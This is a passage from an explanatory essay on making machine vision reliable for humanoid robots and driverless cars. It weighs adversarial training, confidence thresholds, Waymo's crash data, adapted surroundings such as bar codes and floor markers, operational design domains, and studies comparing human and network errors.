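Some developers of humanoid robots want their machines to share human senses for a different reason, which is that people could then tell when a robot is likely to fail. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) lists "dream requirements" for robots that walk and handle objects. One is to rely only on passive colour vision, meaning cameras that record existing light and project none. If a room is too dark for a person, "it's obvious that it's too dark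 for the robot to see". Another reason for the requirement is that sensors that project a pattern of light can work poorly outdoors.

Calvert also wants robots to work without fiducial markers, the printed patterns that laboratories stick on objects so robots can locate them. He argues that a humanoid should be able to take over a person's job without anyone adjusting the building, and that it would be better if robots read the same signs and maps as people.

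His own laboratory has moved in that direction. In 2023 its robot Nadia still used printed markers in a session on opening a push door. By 2026 a newer robot, Alex, worked from two colour cameras set about as far apart as human eyes. In March 2026 the developers adapted one of Alex's laboratory routines to a real door in a break room. In laboratory tests that April, Alex approached and opened a push door 11 consecutive times and a pull door 12 consecutive times. An expert had written the routine for each door, and the runs were short enough that 11 straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate above 20 per cent.

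The predictability argument works for darkness but not for the railing, where a person sees nothing wrong and the stereo software can be wrong by metres. People could predict a robot's mistakes from their own vision only if its software made the same kinds of mistakes they do, and similar cameras don't ensure that. The restriction can also delay detection. In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before there was enough light for the camera to show her.

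### Training on more, and on worse

All three approaches need networks that cope with a wider range of scenes, and the most direct method is to broaden the training data. Karpathy's recipe was data that is huge, clean and diverse. A company with many cars on the road can collect recordings of moments when its software did badly, label them correctly, add similar scenes and retrain the network. Developers also add artificial frost, blur or noise to existing images for variety. With both methods, somebody has to have recorded or thought of a difficulty before the network can learn from it.

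Adversarial training replaces some of that foresight with a search. Aleksander Madry and colleagues framed it as a min-max problem, as Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, explain. In the notation used earlier for attacks, it is

min over f of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and E is the average over images. The developer then looks for the model f that makes this average worst-case loss as small as possible. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between the two parts:

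1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run the attacker's search on each image for several steps.
3. Attach the correct labels to the altered images and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
4. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the old alterations no longer mislead the new weights as well.

With ten search steps per image, this takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

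The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses a set of small photographs in ten categories, and its main test lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. People barely notice such changes. By 2024 the best models on the ranking classified about three-quarters of the pictures correctly under this attack, against well over 90 per cent without it. An attacker could therefore still cause an error on about one picture in four, on a far easier task than driving. (This is a worst-case figure and doesn't predict how often a model fails in ordinary use.)

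Shua and colleagues rank adversarial training among the most effective defences, but they note that progress on standard benchmarks had been limited in recent years. They also describe a limitation that higher scores wouldn't fix: a model learns to resist only the changes in Δ, and developers normally choose one kind of change at a time. Training against faint changes to the whole image doesn't prepare a model for a sticker of any colour that covers 5 per cent of it. Shua and colleagues knew of no defence that handled both.

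### Knowing when to stop

A machine that makes mistakes can still be safe if it detects difficult cases and handles them cautiously. When the software's confidence falls below a set threshold, the machine slows down, stops or refers the case to a person. Suppose a system classifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. If it refers the 200 objects with the lowest confidence scores to a person, and these include 80 of the errors, it makes only 20 errors on the remaining 9,800, and its error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

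Having a machine stop when it is uncertain prevents errors only if it is uncertain in the cases it would get wrong. When inputs differ from its training data, a network can be wrong and highly confident, and an attacker can search for changes to the input that cause such errors. Stopping can also be dangerous, since other drivers may hit a car that halts in a traffic lane.

Waymo uses a form of this method, which it calls remote assistance. In unusual situations, the car can contact a human agent for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely, and that an outside auditor found the programme follows industry best practice. The company doesn't say how often its cars contact an agent, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' success depends on people.

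### If a human can see it

How good does a vision system have to be before it can go into a car? The answer that Hu and colleagues give, that it should withstand any distortion that people withstand, needs numbers before anyone can test it. They began by putting every distortion on one scale, using an image-quality measure called visual information fidelity, or VIF. It equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image gets worse. They defined the visual change as

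Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

and set it to zero if people couldn't see the change or if it improved the picture.

Their volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used 1,000 pairs of clear and distorted images for each kind of distortion and showed every image to five people. They then sorted the answers by Δᵥ to find where human accuracy begins to drop significantly, which for frost was 0.84. At a separate threshold of 0.91, people start to give different answers for the clear and frosted versions, whether or not the answers are right.

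To test a model, the software draws many batches of images, adds random amounts of frost within the human range and calculates how much accuracy the model loses. It passes if

Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

where Δm is the accuracy on clear images minus the accuracy on frosted ones, σ is the uncertainty in that difference, and the factor 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 99.57 per cent on clear images and 99.07 per cent on frosted ones. That loss of half a percentage point is enough to fail. None of the 13 models in the study met the requirements at this level of confidence, although several came close on giving consistent answers.

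This test is stricter for machines than for people. The volunteers' accuracy could fall a little, as long as the drop wasn't statistically significant. A model that did exactly as well on frosted images as on clear ones would still fail, because σ is always above zero. The test is also too easy in one way, because it compares a model only with itself. In the researchers' example of the accuracy requirement, a model meets it by getting one image in three right both before and after the change. A regulator would need to add a minimum accuracy.

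The results also suggest which kinds of training help. On a set of much smaller pictures, frost within the human range lowered a standard network's score by 3.9 percentage points. A network trained on artificially distorted images lost only 1.9 points, though the two networks also differed in size. One given a form of adversarial training lost 5.3 points, more than the standard network, so learning to resist an attacker's changes evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to bad weather. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

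### What driverless cars have achieved

The strongest practical evidence for improving the machine comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers on streets built for human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison with those drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund.

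| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Comparison group | Human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, without freeways | Human drivers in the same places and years, about 222 billion miles |
| Main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police |
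| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two injury figures are close, but both analyses depend on the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. IIHS also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because federal rules at the time made companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. It counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. Even if it had wrongly left out another 36, the crash rate would still be half that of human drivers. The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

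Waymo breaks its injury crashes down by type, and some of the largest reductions are in crashes where seeing the road matters most. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians, while Waymo's cars had seven. For single-vehicle crashes, the figures were 72 and two. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

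Better vision can't explain all of Waymo's safety record, because software doesn't drink, get drowsy or look at a phone, and the comparison group includes people who do. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven little so far, and none of its cities has much snow.

Waymo's record also provides little evidence for using cameras alone, because its cars use lidar and radar as well. According to IIHS, no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate for a camera-only fleet.

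### Maps and chosen cities

According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that these cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. If the company has picked easy places and prepared them in detail, its record is weak evidence of how well machines would drive on unfamiliar streets.

Waymo's method partly addresses the objection that its cars drive in easy conditions. It compares the cars with people driving in the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Choosing quiet streets would therefore lower the human crash rate in the comparison too. But the method can't show how the same cars would do in a city with snow.

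The car's reliance on maps is harder to dismiss. The software uses a detailed map to predict where kerbs, lanes and signs will be, much as a driver uses experience on a familiar route, and Waymo repaired its pole error partly by adding road edges to its maps. Supporters can answer that a map changes nothing in the street, so a company can make one without asking the city or affecting other road users. A map also can't show a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a load that fell from a lorry a minute ago. The car has to detect those itself, and the large drop in pedestrian injuries suggests that it usually does.

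That answer is persuasive for people and loose objects, but less so for the fixed parts of the road. A car that needs a map still relies on preparation, although it is stored in the car's memory instead of built into the street. Waymo limits its operational design domain to mapped areas, so its cars don't drive where the map ends.

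## The case for adapting the surroundings

Waymo gives its cars maps of the street, but people can also adapt the street to suit the cars. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that many successful machines already depend on this kind of adaptation, which he calls enveloping.

### Floridi's envelope

Floridi explains in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) that an envelope, in robotics, is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. When a robot arm is bolted to a factory floor, engineers bring each part into that space at the angle the arm requires. Floridi extends the word to everything people arrange so that a limited machine can do its job. The envelope may come with the machine, as it does with a dishwasher, or it may be an industrial building laid out around the machine.

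A dishwasher doesn't have to identify dishes, choose how to scrub them or work out what its task includes, because a person has already picked out the dishes, stacked them and closed the door. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, describes the trouble a humanoid robot would have doing the same job at the sink. It would have to avoid using an abrasive brush on a non-stick pan, and it might mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Its task would also be vague, since "wash dishes" could include hunting for dirty cups around the house or sweeping up broken glass.

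The owner of a robotic lawnmower lays a wire around the edge of the lawn. The mower detects the wire, so it doesn't have to tell grass from a flower bed. In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2014) calls such machines "as stupid as your old refrigerator" and says the most successful AI systems are those whose surroundings people have shaped around their limits. In a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) wrote that machines outperform people at a growing number of tasks "because we are making the world increasingly friendly to them". Carmakers, for example, build an artificial environment around their industrial robots.

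Floridi's later work explains why this helps. Contributors to a symposium on the website Syndicate about his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discuss his distinction between difficult tasks, which take skill, and complex ones, which take a lot of computation. Adapting the surroundings can make a task far more complex, but this suits a computer if the task also becomes less difficult. He contrasts chess, whose rules define every possible move, with football, whose rules only forbid some of the things players might do. AI does much better in settings that resemble chess. A street is more like football, because people jaywalk even though traffic law forbids it, while a warehouse under one owner is more like chess.

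Floridi's argument also rests on a low opinion of what machines can do, which is now outdated. In 2014 he wrote that wasps coped with the world better than any robot and that chatbots hadn't made "a single step forward". In 2011 he had said that driverless vehicles were having less trouble because their surroundings had become more suitable, not because machines had become intelligent. This is partly true. *Enveloping the World* counts satellites, sensors and radio tags as enveloping, and driverless cars do use satellite positioning and stored maps. But Waymo's cars share the road with the same pedestrians and cyclists as everyone else, and that part of their surroundings hasn't been adapted. Their safety record suggests that much of the improvement came from better sensors and software. Changing a particular sign or door could still be cheaper than improving every machine that has to recognize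 it.

### An argument from manufactured things

An engineer can make the case without taking any view on intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Factories make many of the things a machine has to read, and they make them to a standard.
- The maker knows the correct label from the start.
- The maker chose the marks for human eyes, and other marks may be easier for machines.
- So changing the mark can cost less than solving vision in general.

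A network reading a stop sign has to work out from a few blurred pixels what the sign's makers already knew. A mark designed for machines would probably work better because, as *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) argues, agents that perceive differently face different tasks, even when their surroundings and goals are identical. Stop signs were designed only for human drivers, who see a red sign with a word on it, while lidar detects a flat plate with eight edges.

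The saving depends on how many things need changing. Suppose a warehouse needs 10,000 floor stickers at $1 each, and a country needs new faces for five million road signs at $50 each. The stickers would cost $10,000 and the sign faces $250 million, and both would need replacing when they wear out. Better software is expensive to develop, but copying it into another car costs almost nothing. However, Tesla has said that the last fractions of a per cent in accuracy are vastly harder to get than the first 99 per cent, whereas the price of a sticker doesn't rise in that way.

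A stop sign fits most of the argument, because it has a standard design and its meaning never changes. But its large, plain shape already suits a distant camera quite well. With the camera described earlier, the sign is about a dozen pixels wide at 100 metres. A code of ten squares by ten would get little more than one pixel per square, too few to read, while the red octagon might still be recognisable. A coarser code of four squares by four, with a border one square wide, could work because it would get two pixels per square. It would allow 65,536 patterns, so designers could leave most of them unused and treat any unused pattern as evidence of damage. A radio transmitter could avoid the camera's limits. Robbins suggests devices built into the road, which a car could read when mud or fog hides the sign.

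The changeover is a bigger problem. Cars still have to read the old stop signs until the authorities have converted nearly all of them, so carmakers can't save money on vision for years. Even afterwards, a car would need some way to cope with a stolen or knocked-down sign.

A glass door is a better candidate for adaptation. Its owner can cheaply add a strip of tape at the height of a robot's sensors, and doesn't have to wait for anyone else, because a robot in the building benefits as soon as that building's doors are marked. The tape lets the robot detect the door, but not whether it is open. The robot still has to sense the door's position, or the door has to transmit it.

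The argument fails for a child in the road. Nobody controls where children go, and carmakers can't count on every child wearing a reflective jacket. People can only adapt the road, for example with a fence or a lower speed limit.

This also complicates the case for adapting stop signs. If a car needs excellent vision to avoid children, it may be able to read signs with the same equipment at little extra cost. Supporters of adaptation can reply that a car has to read a sign to obey it, but can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. However, avoiding something that moves can require recognising it first. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software used its label for the pedestrian to predict where she would go.

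### Bar codes, cheques and warehouse floors

Shops, banks and warehouses started adapting objects for machines decades ago, and their experience shows which special marks people kept after cameras improved and machines could read ordinary print.

American supermarkets began scanning bar codes in 1974. Every packet already carried its name in ordinary lettering, but no scanner at the time could read that reliably at a till. A bar code reduces the task to measuring the widths of dark and light stripes, and it includes a check for errors. In the 12-digit American code, the scanner adds up the digits in the odd positions, multiplies the sum by three and adds the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. For the number 036000291452,

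3 × (0 + 6 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 5) + (3 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 4 + 2) = 42 + 18 = 60

If a smudge makes the scanner read the 6 as a 5, the total falls to 57 and the scanner rejects the number. The check catches every error in a single digit. A neural network that recognises the packet from its picture and lettering has no comparable guarantee.

Cameras can now read much of the lettering on a packet, but shops have kept the bar code. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a packet that is printed anyway, and it identifies the exact size and flavour, which can be hard to tell from the front.

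At the end of the 1950s, American banks adopted a set of blocky digits in magnetic ink for the account details along the bottom of a cheque. A reader magnetises the ink, and each digit's shape produces its own signal as it passes the reading head, even if a rubber stamp covers it. People can read the digits too. Customers went on writing the amount by hand, and clerks typed it in. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs developed neural networks that could read handwritten amounts, and banks used them on millions of cheques. Today a customer can pay in a cheque by photographing it with a phone. The camera can't detect the ink's magnetism, so software reads the digits from the image using ordinary image recognition, but the cheque still has the standard digits in the same place.

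The use of special typefaces declined more. OCR-A, introduced in 1968, had simplified letters that early scanners could tell apart. Most offices no longer needed it once scanners could read ordinary type. Passports still use a related typeface, OCR-B, in two lines that include check digits. Postal services combine the two approaches. A sorting machine reads the ordinary address on an envelope and prints a bar code there, so later machines don't have to read the address.

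In warehouses and factories, the earliest driverless vehicles followed wires under the floor, and changing a route meant cutting into concrete. Many newer vehicles use lidar to find their position from walls and racks instead. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put a grid of stickers with square codes on the floor. A camera on the underside of each robot reads a sticker to determine the robot's exact position, and the robot then drives on to the next one. Fences keep people out of the area. Amazon greatly expanded this system after the purchase, and in 2022 it also introduced Proteus, a robot designed to move among its staff.

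The marks that lasted are cheap, and they carry information that an object's ordinary appearance doesn't, such as an exact product number, a position on a bare floor or a check digit. Marks that only repeated ordinary print in a simpler form were easier to replace. By that standard, a machine-readable pattern that just means "stop" may not be worth adding, since the octagon already means that and cameras keep improving. A pattern that also identified the lane the sign applies to would be more useful, because it could resolve the ambiguity of the sign at the forked junction, which better vision alone might not.

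These examples are biased towards adaptation, because people remember the schemes that succeeded. The shops, banks and warehouses also controlled their own tills, paperwork and floors, whereas no carmaker controls the streets.

### Keeping machines where they work

A stricter form of the argument is that people should restrict the machine to places it can already handle. An operational design domain sets those limits. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE International, the engineering body behind the levels of driving automation. The definition covers place, weather, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, gives the examples of a slow passenger pod limited to fixed urban routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system limited to four-lane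 divided roads in dry conditions.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) provides a common scheme for describing these conditions, mainly for Levels 3 and 4. A Level 5 system, by definition, has an unlimited domain. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, from a German research institute, treats a precisely defined domain as a basic requirement for safe automated driving. But manufacturers describe their own domains, and the guidance available to them had been "very general", according to Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD*.

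A domain can also depend on how well somebody else maintains the road. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for slow traffic on motorways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. If the road authority lets the markings fade on a stretch of motorway, that stretch is no longer in the domain, even though the car hasn't changed. So restricting when and where the machine operates can create pressure to adapt the surroundings as well.

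Uber's car in Tempe was within its domain when it killed a pedestrian. The domain described the general conditions but did not limit what might appear in them. Robbins, a philosopher who was at Delft University of Technology when he wrote his paper, wants a tighter restriction. Floridi uses enveloping to explain when machines succeed. Robbins uses "envelopment" to decide when people should accept them. His starting point is that nobody can say exactly why a neural network reached a particular decision. He thinks this is tolerable if people know five other things about the machine:

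- Training data: what examples it learned from. A system for detecting skin cancer that has learned mostly from pale skin will do worse on dark skin.
- Inputs: what information reaches it, and how it combines the data from different sensors.
- Functions: what it is for, so that people can test how well it does the job.
- Outputs: everything it can do, including harmful things.
- Boundaries: the physical or virtual limits on the situations it can meet.

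Robbins gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It can only output legal moves, so it would be harmless even if someone fed it security-camera footage from all over the world. A driverless car faces an endless variety of inputs, and its outputs can kill people. Robbins argues that if people can't limit the inputs a machine receives, they have to make sure that nothing it can do in response will cause serious harm.

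To envelop driverless cars fully, a city would have to fit signs and lane lines with transmitters and ban pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from the road. The cars could not leave the enveloped area. Robbins accepts that this may be too costly or implausible, but concludes that using the cars without these changes would be unethical.

Waymo's results seriously challenge that conclusion. Its cars operate among pedestrians and human drivers and, by the company's own comparison, have far fewer injury crashes than people do. Finding this out didn't require a list of every possible input. Robbins discusses a similar case, a hospital robot that decides which patients to treat first. He allows that it might do less harm than human staff, but says proving this is "next to impossible", especially before anyone uses it. Waymo obtained that proof, or much of it, but only by driving millions of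 miles among people who hadn't agreed to take part. Robbins's argument therefore still applies to a new system with no record, such as Uber's in 2018, but it is much weaker against one with a long, good record in the same conditions.

### A robot that knows one flat

An early technical proposal for keeping a machine in a known place came from three researchers at Princeton. Song, Zhang and Xiao (2015), in *Robot In a Room*, observed that a household robot rarely needs to recognise every object in the world, because it stays in one home. Their plan left the home as it was and gave the robot detailed knowledge of it:

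1. The robot scans the rooms with four depth cameras mounted 1.4 metres above the floor. It moves 30 centimetres, turns two full circles and moves on, while everything else stays still.
2. Software joins the recordings into a three-dimensional map and picks the smallest set of images that it can find to cover the whole space.
3. People online label every object in those images. Song and colleagues estimated that this would take about an hour and $100 for a typical flat.
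4. In use, the robot finds its position from walls and other fixed structures, subtracts them from the image and matches what remains to the objects it knows.
5. If a large area remains unidentified, it sends the image to a person.

The system was tested in a kitchen, an office and two larger shared spaces after some objects had been moved and new ones added. The table gives the results for recognising the kind of object at each pixel. The first two rows compare versions of the same older recognition method.

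| System | Pixels it got right | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, trained on other places | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Older method, retrained on these places | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Full *Robot In a Room* system | 86.6% | 96.9% |
| Full system with human help | 91.0% | 97.1% |

Retraining on the right rooms accounts for most of the gain. The full system labels about the same share of pixels correctly as the retrained method, but it leaves doubtful areas blank instead of guessing, so the labels it does give are much more reliable. A general model from 2026 would do far better than 6.7 per cent, and knowing the room in advance would presumably help less now. The system was impractically slow, taking about ten minutes per image, and for simplicity its designers assumed that nothing in the rooms could change shape, which excluded people.

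Song and colleagues compared their plan with Google's self-driving car, which later became Waymo's. The car's map already gave the location of each traffic light, so the software only had to identify the colour.

### Places that change and machines that leave

An obvious objection is that a closed place can change, or the robot can leave it. Someone buys a lamp, builders move a wall, or the robot goes through a door that should have been shut. Song and colleagues said their robot would "break miserably" outside its flat. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) argues more generally that learning systems have many of the same problems as older, hand-engineered robots outside a well-defined and often narrow range of conditions.

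New furniture had little effect on accuracy in the Princeton tests. Leaving the new objects out of the scoring raised the share of correct labels only from 96.9 to 97.1 per cent. The system could treat anything unfamiliar as new because it could recognise almost everything else in the room. This method depends on the surroundings changing slowly. A person can label the few objects a household may acquire each week, but the pedestrians and parked cars on a street change every minute.

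Some machines are easy to confine to a particular area. A robot vacuum cleaner can't climb the stairs, and Waymo's software won't take a car beyond its map. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) suggests beacons to help robots and drones locate themselves inside a shopping centre. A robot could also stop when it loses the signal. Driver assistance has often lacked such limits. Autopilot, for instance, let the driver who died near Williston use it on an unsuitable road. Software could have prevented its use there by checking the road against a map.

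Weather is harder to exclude because fog can form mid-journey. The car then has to detect that its vision is no longer good enough and find somewhere safe to stop, which is a demanding task for machine vision. Restricting the domain reduces what a car has to handle, but the car still needs enough general ability to detect when it has left the domain.

### Weak vision behind good markings

Good markings can also hide how poor a machine's vision is. Suppose a robot misses one in 10,000 glass doors marked with tape, but one in 20 unmarked ones. In a building where every door is marked, the owner sees an excellent record. If a cleaner peels off one strip, the robot becomes 500 times as likely to miss that door, which the owner could not have predicted from the record. The developers may not know about the weakness either, because they have few failures to study.

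Zenil (2014), in *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, proposes measuring this kind of dependence by running a system from many starting conditions, compressing a record of its behaviour each time with an ordinary compression program, and seeing how much the compressed lengths vary. A rock would score close to zero. Zenil says a robot enveloped in friendly surroundings would also score very low, because it can't respond when the surroundings become unfriendly. He didn't calculate a score for any real robot, and the measure detects whether behaviour changes, not whether the new behaviour is right.

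A low score would hardly trouble Floridi, who never claimed that enveloped machines were intelligent. An owner worried about safety can test the machine more directly by covering some of the marks and counting the errors. The owner can then report the error rates with all the marks visible and with some covered, and decide whether the second rate is acceptable for as long as it takes to replace a strip.

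Prepared surroundings also offer a safeguard that ordinary ones don't, because a robot with a list of where the marks should be can treat a missing one as a fault. A warehouse robot that drives to the next point on the grid and finds no sticker can stop and call for help, without having to recognise anything else. The same check won't detect a box left in the aisle where the list has no mark. That takes ordinary obstacle detection, which the owner has to test separately with objects that nobody planned for.

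## Whether machine and human vision are growing alike

Part of the case for special marks is that machines and people use different features to recognise things. Salman and colleagues note that painting a landing pad bright yellow to help a drone find it probably reflects how people recognise objects, and they suggest designing the pad around what a network responds to instead. If human and machine vision become more alike as models improve, such designs may soon be unnecessary, and a city that had bought machine-readable signs would have wasted its money.

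A person and a model can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each recognises 95 objects out of 100, they may miss the same five or have no misses in common. A machine's accuracy determines how much help it needs, but not whether the help that road authorities already give drivers will work for it too. That depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which an object's shape and surface pointed to different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. People call this a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

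The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had recognised correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then chose from 16 categories. The table shows how often answers matched the shape, excluding those that matched neither shape nor texture.

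| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training pictures. All four were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture is often enough to identify the object. Even a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

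To test this explanation, the researchers repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what an object was. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion they tried, except blur. But on ordinary photographs, the share with the right label among its top five guesses fell to 82.6 per cent from 92.9 per cent. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone avoided that loss.

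This result supports improving the machine, because new training data removed most of a large difference without changing the network's design. It also suggests that the difference won't always disappear by itself, since the original training did not reward relying on shape.

### Patterns that people cannot use

Networks can also learn from patterns too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such patterns contain real information about objects:

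1. They took an ordinary photograph, for example of a dog.
2. They altered it slightly, as an attacker would, until a standard network labelled it "cat". To a person it still looked like the same dog.
3. They filed the picture under "cat".
4. They trained a new network entirely on pictures altered and relabelled in this way.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

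To a person, almost all the training labels looked wrong. The new network still learned to recognise real objects.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on small pictures in ten categories | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on the small pictures. The last row is the most surprising, because every dog there might be labelled "cat", and a network that learned from the visible animals would label real dogs as cats. The new network's success shows that it had learned from the faint alterations, and that similar patterns occur in real photographs of cats.

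Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number that a model can compute from an image. For two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the correct label. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

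Suppose the first average is 0.9 for a feature that measures the shape of an animal's ears, and an attacker can reduce it by 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the feature still points to the right answer. If the average for a faint pattern in the fur is only 0.1, the same attack reduces it to −0.2, and the pattern now points to the wrong answer.

Weak patterns like this can be very useful together, even though each is nearly useless alone. If a model adds up 1,000 of them, all unrelated and each scaled to have a variance of 1, it will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time on unaltered images. An attacker who shifts all 1,000 in the wrong direction will make it wrong nearly every time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours these patterns. Reliance on them may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, since both have learned similar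 patterns from similar data.

The account given by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't cover every adversarial example, as they accepted. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights and don't depend on any useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account more broadly, arguing that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

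Whether machines should ignore these patterns is also debatable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people might use them too if they could see them. Removing them made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. A real but invisible pattern could be useful in a medical scan, but it adds little on a stop sign, because the sign's designers already made it easy to recognise from its visible features.

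### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

By 2021 the best models had caught up with people on many distorted images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of pictures. Five sets changed the style of the pictures, for example to sketches or silhouettes. The other 12 applied distortions such as noise, blur and low contrast at various strengths. People made 85,120 judgements in a darkened laboratory. Several people saw each picture, so the researchers could check whether people and models failed on the same ones.

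They measured this with error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that their accuracy alone would produce. If each gets 80 per cent right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent of the pictures. An observed agreement of 68 per cent scores 0, and 84 per cent scores 0.5. Without this correction, two accurate observers would look similar just because both are usually right.

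Several models matched or beat people in average accuracy across all the sets. A model called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin. More training data helped more than any new design did.

Errors converged much less. The more accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. These were also the sets where people still did better than the models, so part of the convergence may come from models catching up on pictures that people find easy.

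The models agreed closely with one another, even when their designs were very different. Geirhos and colleagues found that training data affected this agreement more than design did. Two copies of one network trained on different data agreed less than two different networks trained on the same data. This makes using a second network to check a car's first one a weaker safeguard. If both learned from similar photographs, the second is likely to miss many of the same objects.

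Making a model more like people in one way can make it less like them in another. The study included five networks with adversarial training. The stronger this training, the more the networks relied on shape, as people do, but the worse they performed on images with ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

The comparison favored the models in one respect, because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The researchers chose this limit to make the task more like a single pass through a network, and they note that people might do better with more time. A driver approaching a sign usually has several seconds. But the models date from 2021 or earlier, and developers have since trained much larger ones on far more data.

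### Guessing what a machine will answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often predict machines' strangest mistakes, which they shouldn't be able to do if machines really see so differently. They tested people on images that other researchers had made to mislead networks. In one experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as everyday objects. For each, they chose between the network's label and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People also did better than chance with images that looked like television static, with altered handwritten digits and with objects whose surface texture caused networks to make errors from many angles.

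Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much weaker agreement in the same data. Zhou and Firestone had reported that when people chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But chance predicts one match in 48, so someone who matched the network only twice counted as agreeing. The average person matched it on only about 10 per cent of the patterns, though this is well above the 2 per cent expected by chance.

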